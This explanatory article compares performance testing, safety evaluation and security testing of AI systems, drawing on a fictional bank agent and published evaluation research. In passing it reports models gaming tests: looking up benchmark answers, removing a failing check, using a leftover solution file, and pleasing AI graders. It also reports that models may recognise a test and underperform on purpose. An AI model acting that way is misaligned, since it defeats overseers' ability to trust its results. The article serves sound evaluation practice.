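# Performance testing of AI systems and how it differs from safety evaluation

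## Three kinds of test and what each asks

Performance testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system measures how well the system does a task: how often it gets the answer right, how much of the work it finishes, how long it takes and what it costs. Safety evaluation assesses what harm the system could do, tends to do, or would help somebody else do. Data security testing checks whether an attacker can steal, expose or tamper with the data behind the system, or tamper with the system itself. All three can produce a percentage, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

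A hypothetical bank wants to put an AI agent on its customer-service line. An agent is an AI program that works towards a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an account database, with little or no human oversight. Customers write to the bank's agent when they have lost a card, want to dispute a charge or can't see why a payment bounced. The bank has three questions before the line opens.

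- How many of 400 typical requests does the agent settle, and how fast? A performance test gives the answer. Staff pick the requests, write down beforehand what counts as "settled", and run them.
- What does the agent do when a request would harm someone? This is a matter for a safety evaluation. One customer wants to move her life savings to an account number that a "police officer" read to her over the phone. Another asks for an alert whenever his estranged wife uses their joint card. Both have logged in honestly, and neither is attacking the bank.
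- Can an outsider get another customer's record out of it? For that the bank needs a data security test. Testers type in account numbers that aren't theirs, pretend to be from the IT department, or upload a document with instructions to the agent hidden in the text (a trick called prompt injection).

### The model and the system around it

The bank rents the language model inside its agent from a developer and adds its own parts: written instructions, a tool that looks up accounts, a store of policy documents, a filter on outgoing messages and a login page. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, defines a model as a computer program, often one that has learned from data, that takes inputs and generates outputs. A system combines one or more models with other components into an application that people can use. CeSIA,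 a French centre for AI safety, includes among those components standing instructions, databases the model can search and "scaffolding" (the prompts and code that steer the model through a task). *Article 3* of the EU AI Act also has separate definitions for a general-purpose AI model, which other companies can build into many different products, and a general-purpose AI system, which is based on such a model.

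A test of the model alone can miss most of what matters about the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), its outline for a future standard. If an organisation wants to measure the security of its AI system but tests only the model, it will leave out the infrastructure, and its findings won't reflect the security of the system. NIST also points out that different organisations in the supply chain know different things. The developer understands the model but probably doesn't know what a bank's customers will do with it, while the bank knows its customers but probably doesn't understand the model.

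Suppose the bank builds three versions of its agent from the same model. Version A is pushed by its instructions to finish every request, but its lookup tool can open only the logged-in customer's account. Version B passes anything unusual to staff, but its lookup tool opens any account number the model enters. Version C has the same lookup tool as Version B, but its instructions are to look for signs of fraud or coercion and handle ordinary requests as normal. The bank and the scores are fictional.

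| | Requests settled, of 400 | Harmful requests carried out, of 60 | Strangers' records obtained, in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 372 | 31 | 0 |
| Version B | 236 | 2 | 44 |
| Version C | 366 | 3 | 41 |

Version A handles ordinary requests well, but it will also help a fraudster empty someone's account. Its zero in the last column is due to the tool, which cannot open a stranger's record, and not to the model. Version B carries out almost no harmful requests, but it leaves 164 customers for the staff. It also still gives away some records, because a thief who types "what's my balance?" with somebody else's account number doesn't look unusual. Version C would probably do best in a sales demonstration, but it would give away a customer's record about one time in five.

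### Two meanings of "performance testing"

Software engineers use "performance testing" to mean any testing of how responsive a system is under different volumes of load, which has little to do with whether its answers are right. ISTQB, an international board that certifies software testers, uses the term this way in its *Certified Tester Foundation Level Specialist Syllabus Performance Testing* (2018). Testers usually measure response time. They may also measure how much memory and processing power the system uses, and how many users or how much data it can handle before it misses its targets. A load test raises traffic through levels that the operator realistically expects. A stress test pushes the system to its limit or past it, or reduces the available memory or bandwidth. A spike test sends a sudden burst of traffic and checks that the system returns to normal, and an endurance test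 runs long enough to reveal faults that develop slowly.

For the bank, a load test might simulate 5,000 customers writing in at once on a morning when card payments have failed. The agent could pass that test by answering all of them within two seconds, even if every answer was wrong.

In machine learning, "performance" mostly means accuracy or task success, the share of questions a model answers correctly or of jobs it completes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses the word this way in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a capability evaluation as a test of a model's performance on certain tasks. Many such tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models. What counts as good performance depends on what the buyer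 wants. The Network gives the example of software that sorts job applications. An employer who wants to miss no strong candidate needs high recall, while one who wants few weak candidates to get through needs high precision, and the same software may suit the first but not the second.

Some definitions are wide enough for both meanings. The glossary entry *performance testing*, from the software-testing company imbus, gives the ISTQB definition alongside one from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1. Under that standard, a performance test evaluates how far something does its designated job within limits of time and other resources. NIST gives two examples of testing an AI system, one for each meaning: scoring the system on a dataset of inputs with accepted responses, and sending it many queries at once. The EU AI Act defines performance even more broadly, as "the ability of an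 AI system to achieve its intended purpose". The provider states that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the system has less to achieve if the provider claims less for it.

The bank's test of 400 requests draws on both traditions because it records success and time, but it is a load test only if the requests arrive together. One principle in the ISTQB syllabus applies to both senses of performance testing: repeating a test on an unchanged system should give statistically identical results, within a stated tolerance. An agent that words its replies differently each time may resolve a request in one run and fail to resolve it in the next, so the bank would learn more from several runs than from a single run of 400.

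### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A performance test measures how well a system achieves its intended purpose. Safety evaluation also has to cover unintended uses, because people use products in ways the seller never intended. The EU AI Act calls the unintended uses that a provider should anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so an evaluator who lists a system's bad outputs also needs to estimate how likely each one is and how much damage would follow.

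CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides safety evaluations by what they observe. Some look only at the model's outputs, to find out whether it can produce something. Others look at what people do with the model. A model that can output a dangerous laboratory protocol might add nothing to what people can already find with a search engine. CSET puts red-teaming, where people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, in this second group, along with uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model.

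Much of safety evaluation concerns capabilities, propensities and safeguards. A capability is something a model can do when it tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties* gives the example of a system that can write malicious code but does so only when specifically prompted. A test of its coding skill would not reveal this propensity, or vice versa. A safeguard is a measure that stops people from misusing a capability, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its replies.

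The bank's agent has the capability to send transfers of any size. Its propensity, when a customer seems to be acting on a fraudster's instructions, might be to stop and ask questions or to send the money. As a safeguard, the bank could hold every transfer above £5,000 until a member of staff approves it. Suppose a week of testing ends with no money in a fraudster's account. The agent may have been unable to use the transfer tool properly, it may have chosen not to send the money, or the £5,000 rule may have caught every attempt. The score is the same in all three cases, but the next model upgrade could make the agent better at using the tool, and a manager could raise the limit so that the rule no longer catches the same transfers.

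Capability and propensity are also hard to measure separately. CeSIA's example is truthfulness, which requires a model both to know the truth and to be inclined to report it. If a new model gives more true answers than the old one, it may be more honest, or it may just know more.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would be harmful if misused. Like a performance test, it has tasks, a scoring rule and a final percentage, but a high score is a bad sign. Elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability, is therefore important. If they put in too little, a performance test understates the product's ability, but a dangerous-capability test makes a risky model look harmless. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

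### Data security and the two meanings of "AI security"

A data security test adds an adversary, who may target the training data, the data that users enter or the system can look up, or the model itself, a valuable file that the adversary might copy or corrupt. Safety evaluation covers harm from any cause, including an honest customer's bad idea or the agent's own mistake. The two overlap, since a customer whose bank record leaks has been harmed. But they require different work, and NIST lists security, privacy, functional safety, prevention of misuse, and performance and efficiency as separate areas in which an organisation may need to set requirements.

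"AI security" can mean protecting an AI system from attack or measuring how well the AI attacks other systems. NIST's slides for its advisory committee, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), distinguish these meanings. Their summary of the agency's draft cybersecurity guidance uses the headings "Secure" for protecting an organisation's own AI, "Thwart" for protecting the organisation from attackers who use AI, and "Defend" for using AI in its defence. NIST's testing programme has a similar division. Agent security evaluations measure how well models withstand attacks aimed at agents, while a separate group of national security evaluations measures what models can do in cyber, chemical and biological work.

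Someone who hears that a model "scored 90% on a security evaluation" therefore can't tell whether it is hard to break into or good at breaking into other systems. The bank needs to know how hard its own agent is to break into, and a test of that belongs with data security. Skill at breaking in is a dangerous capability, so measuring it is part of safety evaluation. That skill would matter to the bank mainly because criminals might have the same model.

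### Evaluation, verification and validation

Engineers defined testing, evaluation, verification and validation long before chatbots existed, but AI standards bodies are still working out how to apply those definitions to AI. As of 30 July 2026, NIST had published only an outline of its proposed AI standard covering all four. A week later, it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and asked the public to comment on how to define the terms.

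In the outline, NIST treats evaluation as the broadest category. It means using a clear, documented method to find out whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one such method, with a strict, repeatable procedure and a measurable result. Interviews with customers could form part of an evaluation without being a test. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute puts the difference as "did I build the system right?" against "did I build the right system?". If the bank's specification calls for a reply within 30 seconds, verification means timing the replies. Validation might show that many callers are recently bereaved and need a kind of help that the specification doesn't cover.

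"Validation" has a separate, unrelated meaning in machine learning. The EU AI Act and the research literature use "validation data" to mean data that developers use to assess and adjust a model while they are still building it, and "testing data" to mean data they keep for an independent check before release. A developer who reports 94% "validation accuracy" has therefore not shown that the product meets anyone's needs.

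Safety verification means showing that a system meets a stated safety requirement, which is a stronger claim than saying its safety has been evaluated. Suppose the requirement is that the agent never shows one customer's record to another. Version A leaked no records in 200 attempts, which is good evidence, but if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the result is still consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 1.5% (at 95% confidence, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts). Real attackers also look for whatever the testers missed. The bank can get stronger evidence by examining the lookup tool, which is a short piece of ordinary code. If an engineer can show that the code only ever opens the logged-in customer's account, then nothing the model does can retrieve another customer's record through that tool.

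No comparable argument is available for the claim that "the agent never helps a fraudster". The bank would struggle to specify that claim exactly, and its truth depends on how the model behaves. NIST states that formal verification of large models, meaning mathematical proof of how they will behave, is not generally achievable. The Singapore AI Safety Institute likewise finds that current techniques cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems, though it sees a use for proofs about the code and containment around a model. The institute also uses "verification" more loosely, for any justification that a system meets its specification, including red-teaming. A supplier that calls its agent "verified safe" might therefore mean that it has a proof about some code, or that testers spent two weeks trying to break the agent and failed.

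## What a test score can support

Version A of the bank's agent settled 372 of 400 test requests, but the bank wants to know how it will handle the requests that customers send next month. Anyone who uses a test score makes a similar inference from the test questions to something broader. Psychologists face the same problem when they measure personality and intelligence, which they can't observe directly, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their measurement theory.

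### From a phenomenon to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain that starts with a phenomenon, the abstract thing researchers care about. A task stands in for the phenomenon, a metric scores performance on the task, and the researchers then make a claim about the phenomenon. The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as the one in the key. The claim might be that a model that scores 95% is good at mathematical reasoning.

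Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. A model could reason correctly through a GSM8K problem and still lose the point by multiplying two numbers wrongly. The model in the original GSM8K paper used a calculator for this reason. Bean and colleagues would prefer to build the arithmetic into the scoring, because otherwise a gap between two labs' results might come from the calculator. A model can also gain points without reasoning if its training data included the questions, a problem called contamination. Scores dropped significantly when researchers tried new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school maths, but they want a clearer argument from anyone who extends the claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

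People usually want a test score to support a claim about more than the test itself. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes. One way to support such broader claims is to estimate underlying abilities statistically from scores on many benchmarks, as psychologists do with intelligence tests. Kearns found that existing versions of this method mostly measured model size. Bigger models do better at almost everything, so size looks like a general ability unless the analyst accounts for it separately. When Kearns did so, the estimates predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately.

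Bean and colleagues also reviewed the validity of other benchmarks. They collected 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and "language model", which left 2,189. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then read those, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each one. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. The paper's appendix lists 225 definitions as contested and 203 as widely agreed, which would put the contested share slightly above half. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity.

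These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and developers run many of their own safety tests.

Bean and colleagues' example of a contested term is "harmlessness". The bank's agent might warn a customer twice that the "police officer" is probably a fraudster, then send the money when she insists. One tester might count this as a harmful request carried out, and another might say that she has the right to decide what to do with her own money. Version A carried out 31 harmful requests out of 60, but a different definition could reduce that count to 20 with no change to the agent. "Reasoning" is also a contested term, but everybody agrees on the answer to a GSM8K problem.

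### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Even if everyone agrees on the definitions, a score can be used to answer two different questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions that could have been included.

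The uncertainty in a score depends on which accuracy the bank wants to measure. If it cares only about its 400 test requests, the only uncertainty is that the agent may answer differently each time, and the bank can measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly by running every request 50 times. If it wants to know about typical requests in general, it also has to allow for chance in which 400 the staff picked, which repeat runs can't remove. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of the work, points out that two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, the test would show that Model A beat Model B on those requests, but not that it is better at that kind of request.

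Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and separated the variation between questions from the variation between runs of the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of puzzles, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but they were less consistent on individual logic questions. An evaluator who wanted a more precise score would therefore do better to add questions to the table puzzles and runs to the logic puzzles. Keller and colleagues prefer a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is. It gives narrower error margins for generalized accuracy but needs more assumptions about the data.

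### How large a lead has to be

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for the uncertainty in a test score. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. GPQA-Diamond, a popular test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. If a model scores 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or 2.8 percentage points, and the margin of error is about 5.6 points. The model's true accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%.

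If a rival system scores 83%, its three-point lead on this test amounts to six questions (164 right against 158). The difference between two separate scores has a wider margin of error than either score, about 7.7 points here, so the rival could be anywhere from nearly 5 points worse to nearly 11 points better.

A paired comparison can reduce the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores. Both models answered the same questions, and the same ones were probably hard for both, so an analyst can look only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

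| How the rival's six-question lead arose | Lead, in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, because only the two totals are available | 3.0 | ±7.7 |
| Rival alone right on 18 questions, first model alone right on 12 | 3.0 | ±5.4 |
| Rival alone right on 6 questions, first model alone right on none | 3.0 | ±2.4 |

The analyst can say that the rival is better only in the last row, and a reader who sees just the two totals can't tell which row applies. Developers could fix this by publishing question-by-question results, or at least the paired margin, as Miller recommends. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to three or more models.

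The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a multilingual maths test, are 250 problems, each in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this dependence in results from Anthropic models, the standard error nearly doubled. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, it tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

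Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that the usual intervals were too narrow. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because p(1 − p) is then zero and so is the margin of error. Safety testers hope for such a result. For example, Version A leaked no records in 200 attempts, so the usual formula gives a leak rate of 0% with no margin of error. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend as one alternative, gives an upper limit of 1.9%.

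### Showing an ability and ruling it out

If a model solves a hard problem without guessing or remembering the answer, the test shows that it can solve that problem. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

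CyberSecEval 2 tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Project Naptime later changed the scaffolding around the same model without retraining it, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A reader of the first result could easily have concluded that the model was useless to hackers.

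Elicitation matters much more for safety claims than for performance claims. A developer making a performance claim usually wants to show that a system can do something, and so has every reason to bring out its full ability. But a developer who wants to release a model may have little reason to keep looking for abilities that would disprove the claim that it is too weak to be dangerous.

In a test of safeguards, a single harmful answer is enough to show that the model can give harmful answers, but even 1,000 refusals don't prove that it will refuse the next request.

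Failed attempts are still evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), a researcher at the security firm APIsec, calculates how strongly they favor one rate of harmful answers over a rate twice as high. Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful prompts in a public benchmark. That result is about 14 times as likely if the model's rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are already big enough for common kinds of harm but about a thousand times too small for rare ones.

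Skilled testers can do better than a longer list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If that team fails to break a model, the failure is nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. In the 0.1% case, it would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. If the team also breaks 90% of safe models, its failure to break a model is no evidence of safety. These figures are illustrative, and a red team would need models it already knew to be safe or unsafe to learn its real rates. But the example shows why "our red team couldn't break it" means little without a record of which other models that team has and hasn't broken.

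### Averages and rare failures

Performance claims are usually about the average. If a bank's AI agent settles 93% of requests, staff handle the rest, and the bank can work out what that costs. Safety claims are more often about the rare case or the worst one, such as a customer losing her life savings, which the agent's success on other requests doesn't make up for.

Measuring an average takes relatively few trials. If an agent settles 930 requests in a random sample of 1,000, its true success rate is probably within 1.6 points of 93%. Suppose the same 1,000 trials also produce no harmful failures. If the true harmful failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean trials is (1 − p) to the power of 1,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, which is therefore the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. In general, the limit after n clean trials is about 3/n, because the natural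 logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The same rule gave the 1.5% limit for Version A's 200 clean attempts.

At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but 1,000 trials without a failure can't rule out 3,000. To rule out more than one failure a day, the testers would need three million trials without a failure.

Even this bound holds only if the trials are a random sample of real use, each trial is independent of the others, and the scorer catches every failure. The scorer is often another AI model, called a judge. If the judge misses 40% of harmful answers, 1,000 trials with no reported failures are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.5%. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will report about 20 failures per 1,000 from a model that never fails. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) describes a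 correction for both errors. Researchers estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its labels with human labels on a small set of answers. They then adjust the pass mark, with an extra allowance because estimates from a small set are rough. This limits the chance of passing a model whose failure rate is above the tolerance. One demonstration in the paper uses 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge, with a tolerance of 25% failures. If the tolerance were 0.1%, a random sample of 100 answers would probably contain no failures, so it couldn't show how many the judge misses.

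Most safety tests also record only one or a few answers to each prompt, although a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five fairly small open models. With randomness switched off, so that each request had only one answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

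An AI judge scored these answers, and its mistakes add up over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make 63% of the requests appear to have drawn a harmful reply, even if none had. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made such mistakes less often than that, at least on that model's answers, so most of the rise for Llama is probably real.

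### Attackers don't sample at random

Random trials estimate how often ordinary customers will happen to make a request that causes the agent to fail, but an attacker looks for those requests on purpose. If one wording in 100,000 gets the agent to disclose a stranger's record, 1,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it, and the 3/n bound will still be correct for ordinary customers. A thief who finds that wording can reuse it or post it online, and the agent will fail close to 100% of the time for anyone who uses it.

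It may not take long to find a wording that gets a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each of their harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the original wording had roughly a one in eight million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. The worst of the 25 rewordings had a 28% chance.

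The attacker can also keep repeating a request. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, a request that succeeds one time in 1,000 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 tries. A limit on repeated attempts would therefore protect the bank, but a test of single answers would not measure that protection.

### Two premises behind safety arguments

Developers often argue from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release or to develop further. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, find that these arguments tend to rest on two premises:

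- If a model doesn't show a capability in evaluations, it probably can't cause harm with that capability.
- Before a model develops a dangerous capability, evaluators will see a weaker "precursor" of it.

The premise about missing capabilities is most plausible when the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators then only need to find what an attacker could get the model to do, so it's enough to be better at this than the attackers are. They can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training or the chance to train it further on the dangerous task. But those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. Evaluators may also be better at this than an amateur but worse than a government with a large budget, whose abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators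 could meet this standard in principle but that current evaluations don't.

The premise is weaker when the worry is that the model might act against its developer's wishes. Such a model might use abilities that no human tester brought out, or recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Further training on the task can counter this where people have good examples to train on, such as known software flaws, but nobody can write examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

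The premise about precursors matters because developers want a warning while they can still act. Suppose they test for the ability to find simple software flaws, and treat a low score as a sign that the next, somewhat larger model won't be able to run a whole cyberattack. This works if the simple ability appears first and developers test at least once before the more dangerous one follows. But the gap may be too short for that, or the two abilities may appear together because they both depend on something else that has just improved. Better scaffolding could have this effect without a new model, as the jump from 5% to 71% suggests.

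Barnett and Thiergart's objection to the precursor premise is mostly about what could happen. They don't give a case in which a dangerous ability arrived without a precursor, and a developer could reasonably reply that abilities have often improved step by step. That pattern is a reason to test often, and it makes a warning likely but not guaranteed. A developer would need a guarantee to treat a low score on the precursor test as permission to continue. Their stronger conclusion, that evaluations can't provide strong evidence that a capability is missing, seems too sweeping when the concern is misuse. On Kaur's calculation, a failed attempt by a team that usually succeeds against unsafe models counts for a good deal. It counts for less against a model that may be hiding what it can do, because the team's record with other models is a poor guide to that case.

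### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

If three million trials are too many to run, testers may be able to predict the result from fewer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the observation that a clean result hides useful information. Two prompts may both get refusals, but one may have a one in 50 chance of a harmful answer and the other a one in a billion chance. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. If the worst prompts in a test set have relatively high elicitation probabilities, that is a warning, even if none of them has yet produced a harmful answer.

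Their method tracks how the highest elicitation probability rises as the set of prompts grows. With 1,000 prompts, they can measure how much higher the probability is for the worst one in 1,000 than for the worst one in 100, then extend the trend to the worst one in 100,000. The method uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability, p, to a score, −log(−log p). For the most dangerous prompts, the theory suggests that this score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to forecast the highest scores in larger sets.

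Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the prediction for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and the method made them 34% of the time across all their settings for this kind of forecast, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin by the standards of performance testing, but without the forecast, a clean result on 900 prompts would be very weak evidence about the worst prompt in 90,000.

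Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but misses the same thing said in other words. To measure harmful answers of any wording, the researchers had to sample many answers to each prompt, so they ran that experiment on a smaller scale. Its forecasts were still fairly accurate.

Angell and colleagues have since reduced the number of samples such measurements need. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this technique, called importance sampling, they estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually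 couldn't use it on a commercial model.

Both methods assume that the prompts in the test resemble the prompts in use. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model's replies, or users who find new purposes for it. They expect the trend to continue to much larger deployments, but checking this would take millions or billions of prompts. At a million uses a day, the 90,000 prompts in their longest forecasts for the worst prompt would arrive in a little over two hours.

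## Controlled tests of performance

A margin of error allows for chance, but a score also depends on how the testers ran the test. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, gave the same nine tests to Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's leading models, at different effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. The model scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort. Both scores are correct, but a buyer who sees the 58 and then pays for the low-effort setting will get a much weaker product.

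### One benchmark run

Two recent guides describe how to run a benchmark. In January 2026 NIST released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments until the end of March. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide that builds on NIST's draft and advises outside evaluators who use tests they did not write.

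The Network's guide doesn't cover interpreting results, red-teaming, propensity tests, uplift studies or tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to agents too. The bank could use it to compare two models, but it would need other guidance to test how well its agent resists a thief.

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a newer model would help its agent settle more requests. It has 400 test requests, but staff will need some of them to adjust the agent's instructions. If they adjust and score on the same requests, they may end up with instructions that suit only those 400, which the Network considers one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. The Network suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping 20–30% for the final score. The bank might explore with five requests, tune on 295 and score on 100. Scoring on fewer requests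 makes the final score less precise, since a score of 93% has a margin of error of about 5 points on 100 requests and 2.5 points on 400. The percentages are a rule of thumb, so the bank could also tune on fewer requests or write more test requests.

The bank then has to decide whether to give both models the same instructions. If it does, the test shows what would happen if the bank swapped the model and changed nothing else. But staff wrote those instructions for the old model, and they may not suit the new one. To learn what each model could do with instructions suited to it, staff would have to tune them separately. The Network accepts either approach, depending on the question, but it wants the same scoring rules for both models.

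The agent also needs its tools, and the testers need a copy of the database with invented customers, so that a mistake doesn't affect anyone's money. Models sometimes use whatever else they have access to. The Network's examples include looking up a benchmark's answers online, removing a check that keeps failing, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access, but they should also read the transcripts, because the score doesn't show how the model got its answers.

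Testers also choose how many attempts to allow. Many coding tests report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time has a pass@3 of 94%, because all three attempts fail only 6.4% of the time. That figure is useful to a programmer who can run three drafts and keep the one that works, but less useful to a bank customer, who usually gets one attempt from the model.

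More reasoning costs more. When Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 35 to 58, its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Testing is also expensive. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that running that OpenAI model through an earlier version of the firm's tests cost $3,013.30. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows that the firm runs four of its nine current tests only once, and cost may be one reason. The bank should test at the setting it plans to pay for and report that setting with the score.

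The scoring method depends on the request. If a customer asks for her balance, a program can compare the agent's figure with the account, which is called exact-match scoring. If she asks the agent to block her card, the program can check the database afterwards. Coding tests similarly run the model's code and check what it does. But a simple program can't tell whether the agent explained a bounced payment clearly, so the bank would probably use another AI model as a judge, with a written marking scheme. The Network advises comparing the judge's marks with people's marks on a sample.

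Some models may learn to produce what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this. This is one commentator's impression, but it's a good reason to keep some human marking.

Finally, the testers average the marks, and the rule for scoring each item can change that average a great deal. In one test of document reading, Artificial Analysis (2026) counts a document as correct only if all 15 of the model's answers about it are right. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each answer right would score 46%.

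### What the main tests count

A question set measures the share of questions a model answers correctly, and an agent test measures the share of tasks the model completes using tools. The table shows the best scores on the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as of 27 October 2026.

| Test | What counts as success | Best model and score |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Right answer to a very hard reasoning or knowledge question | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 68% |
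| CritPt v2, hard subset | Right answer to a research-level physics problem | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 72% |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowing facts, and declining to guess | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 on the test's own scale |
| GDP.pdf | An answer about a long document that meets every point in the marking scheme | Muse Wonder Full (Meta), 33% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | A job at a computer's command line that passes automatic checks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), 67% |
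| Terminal-Bench-Science | A scientific computing job that passes every check | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A code change that a project's maintainer would accept | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| AutomationBench-AA | An office-software job, with no credit if the agent breaks a guardrail | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 78% |
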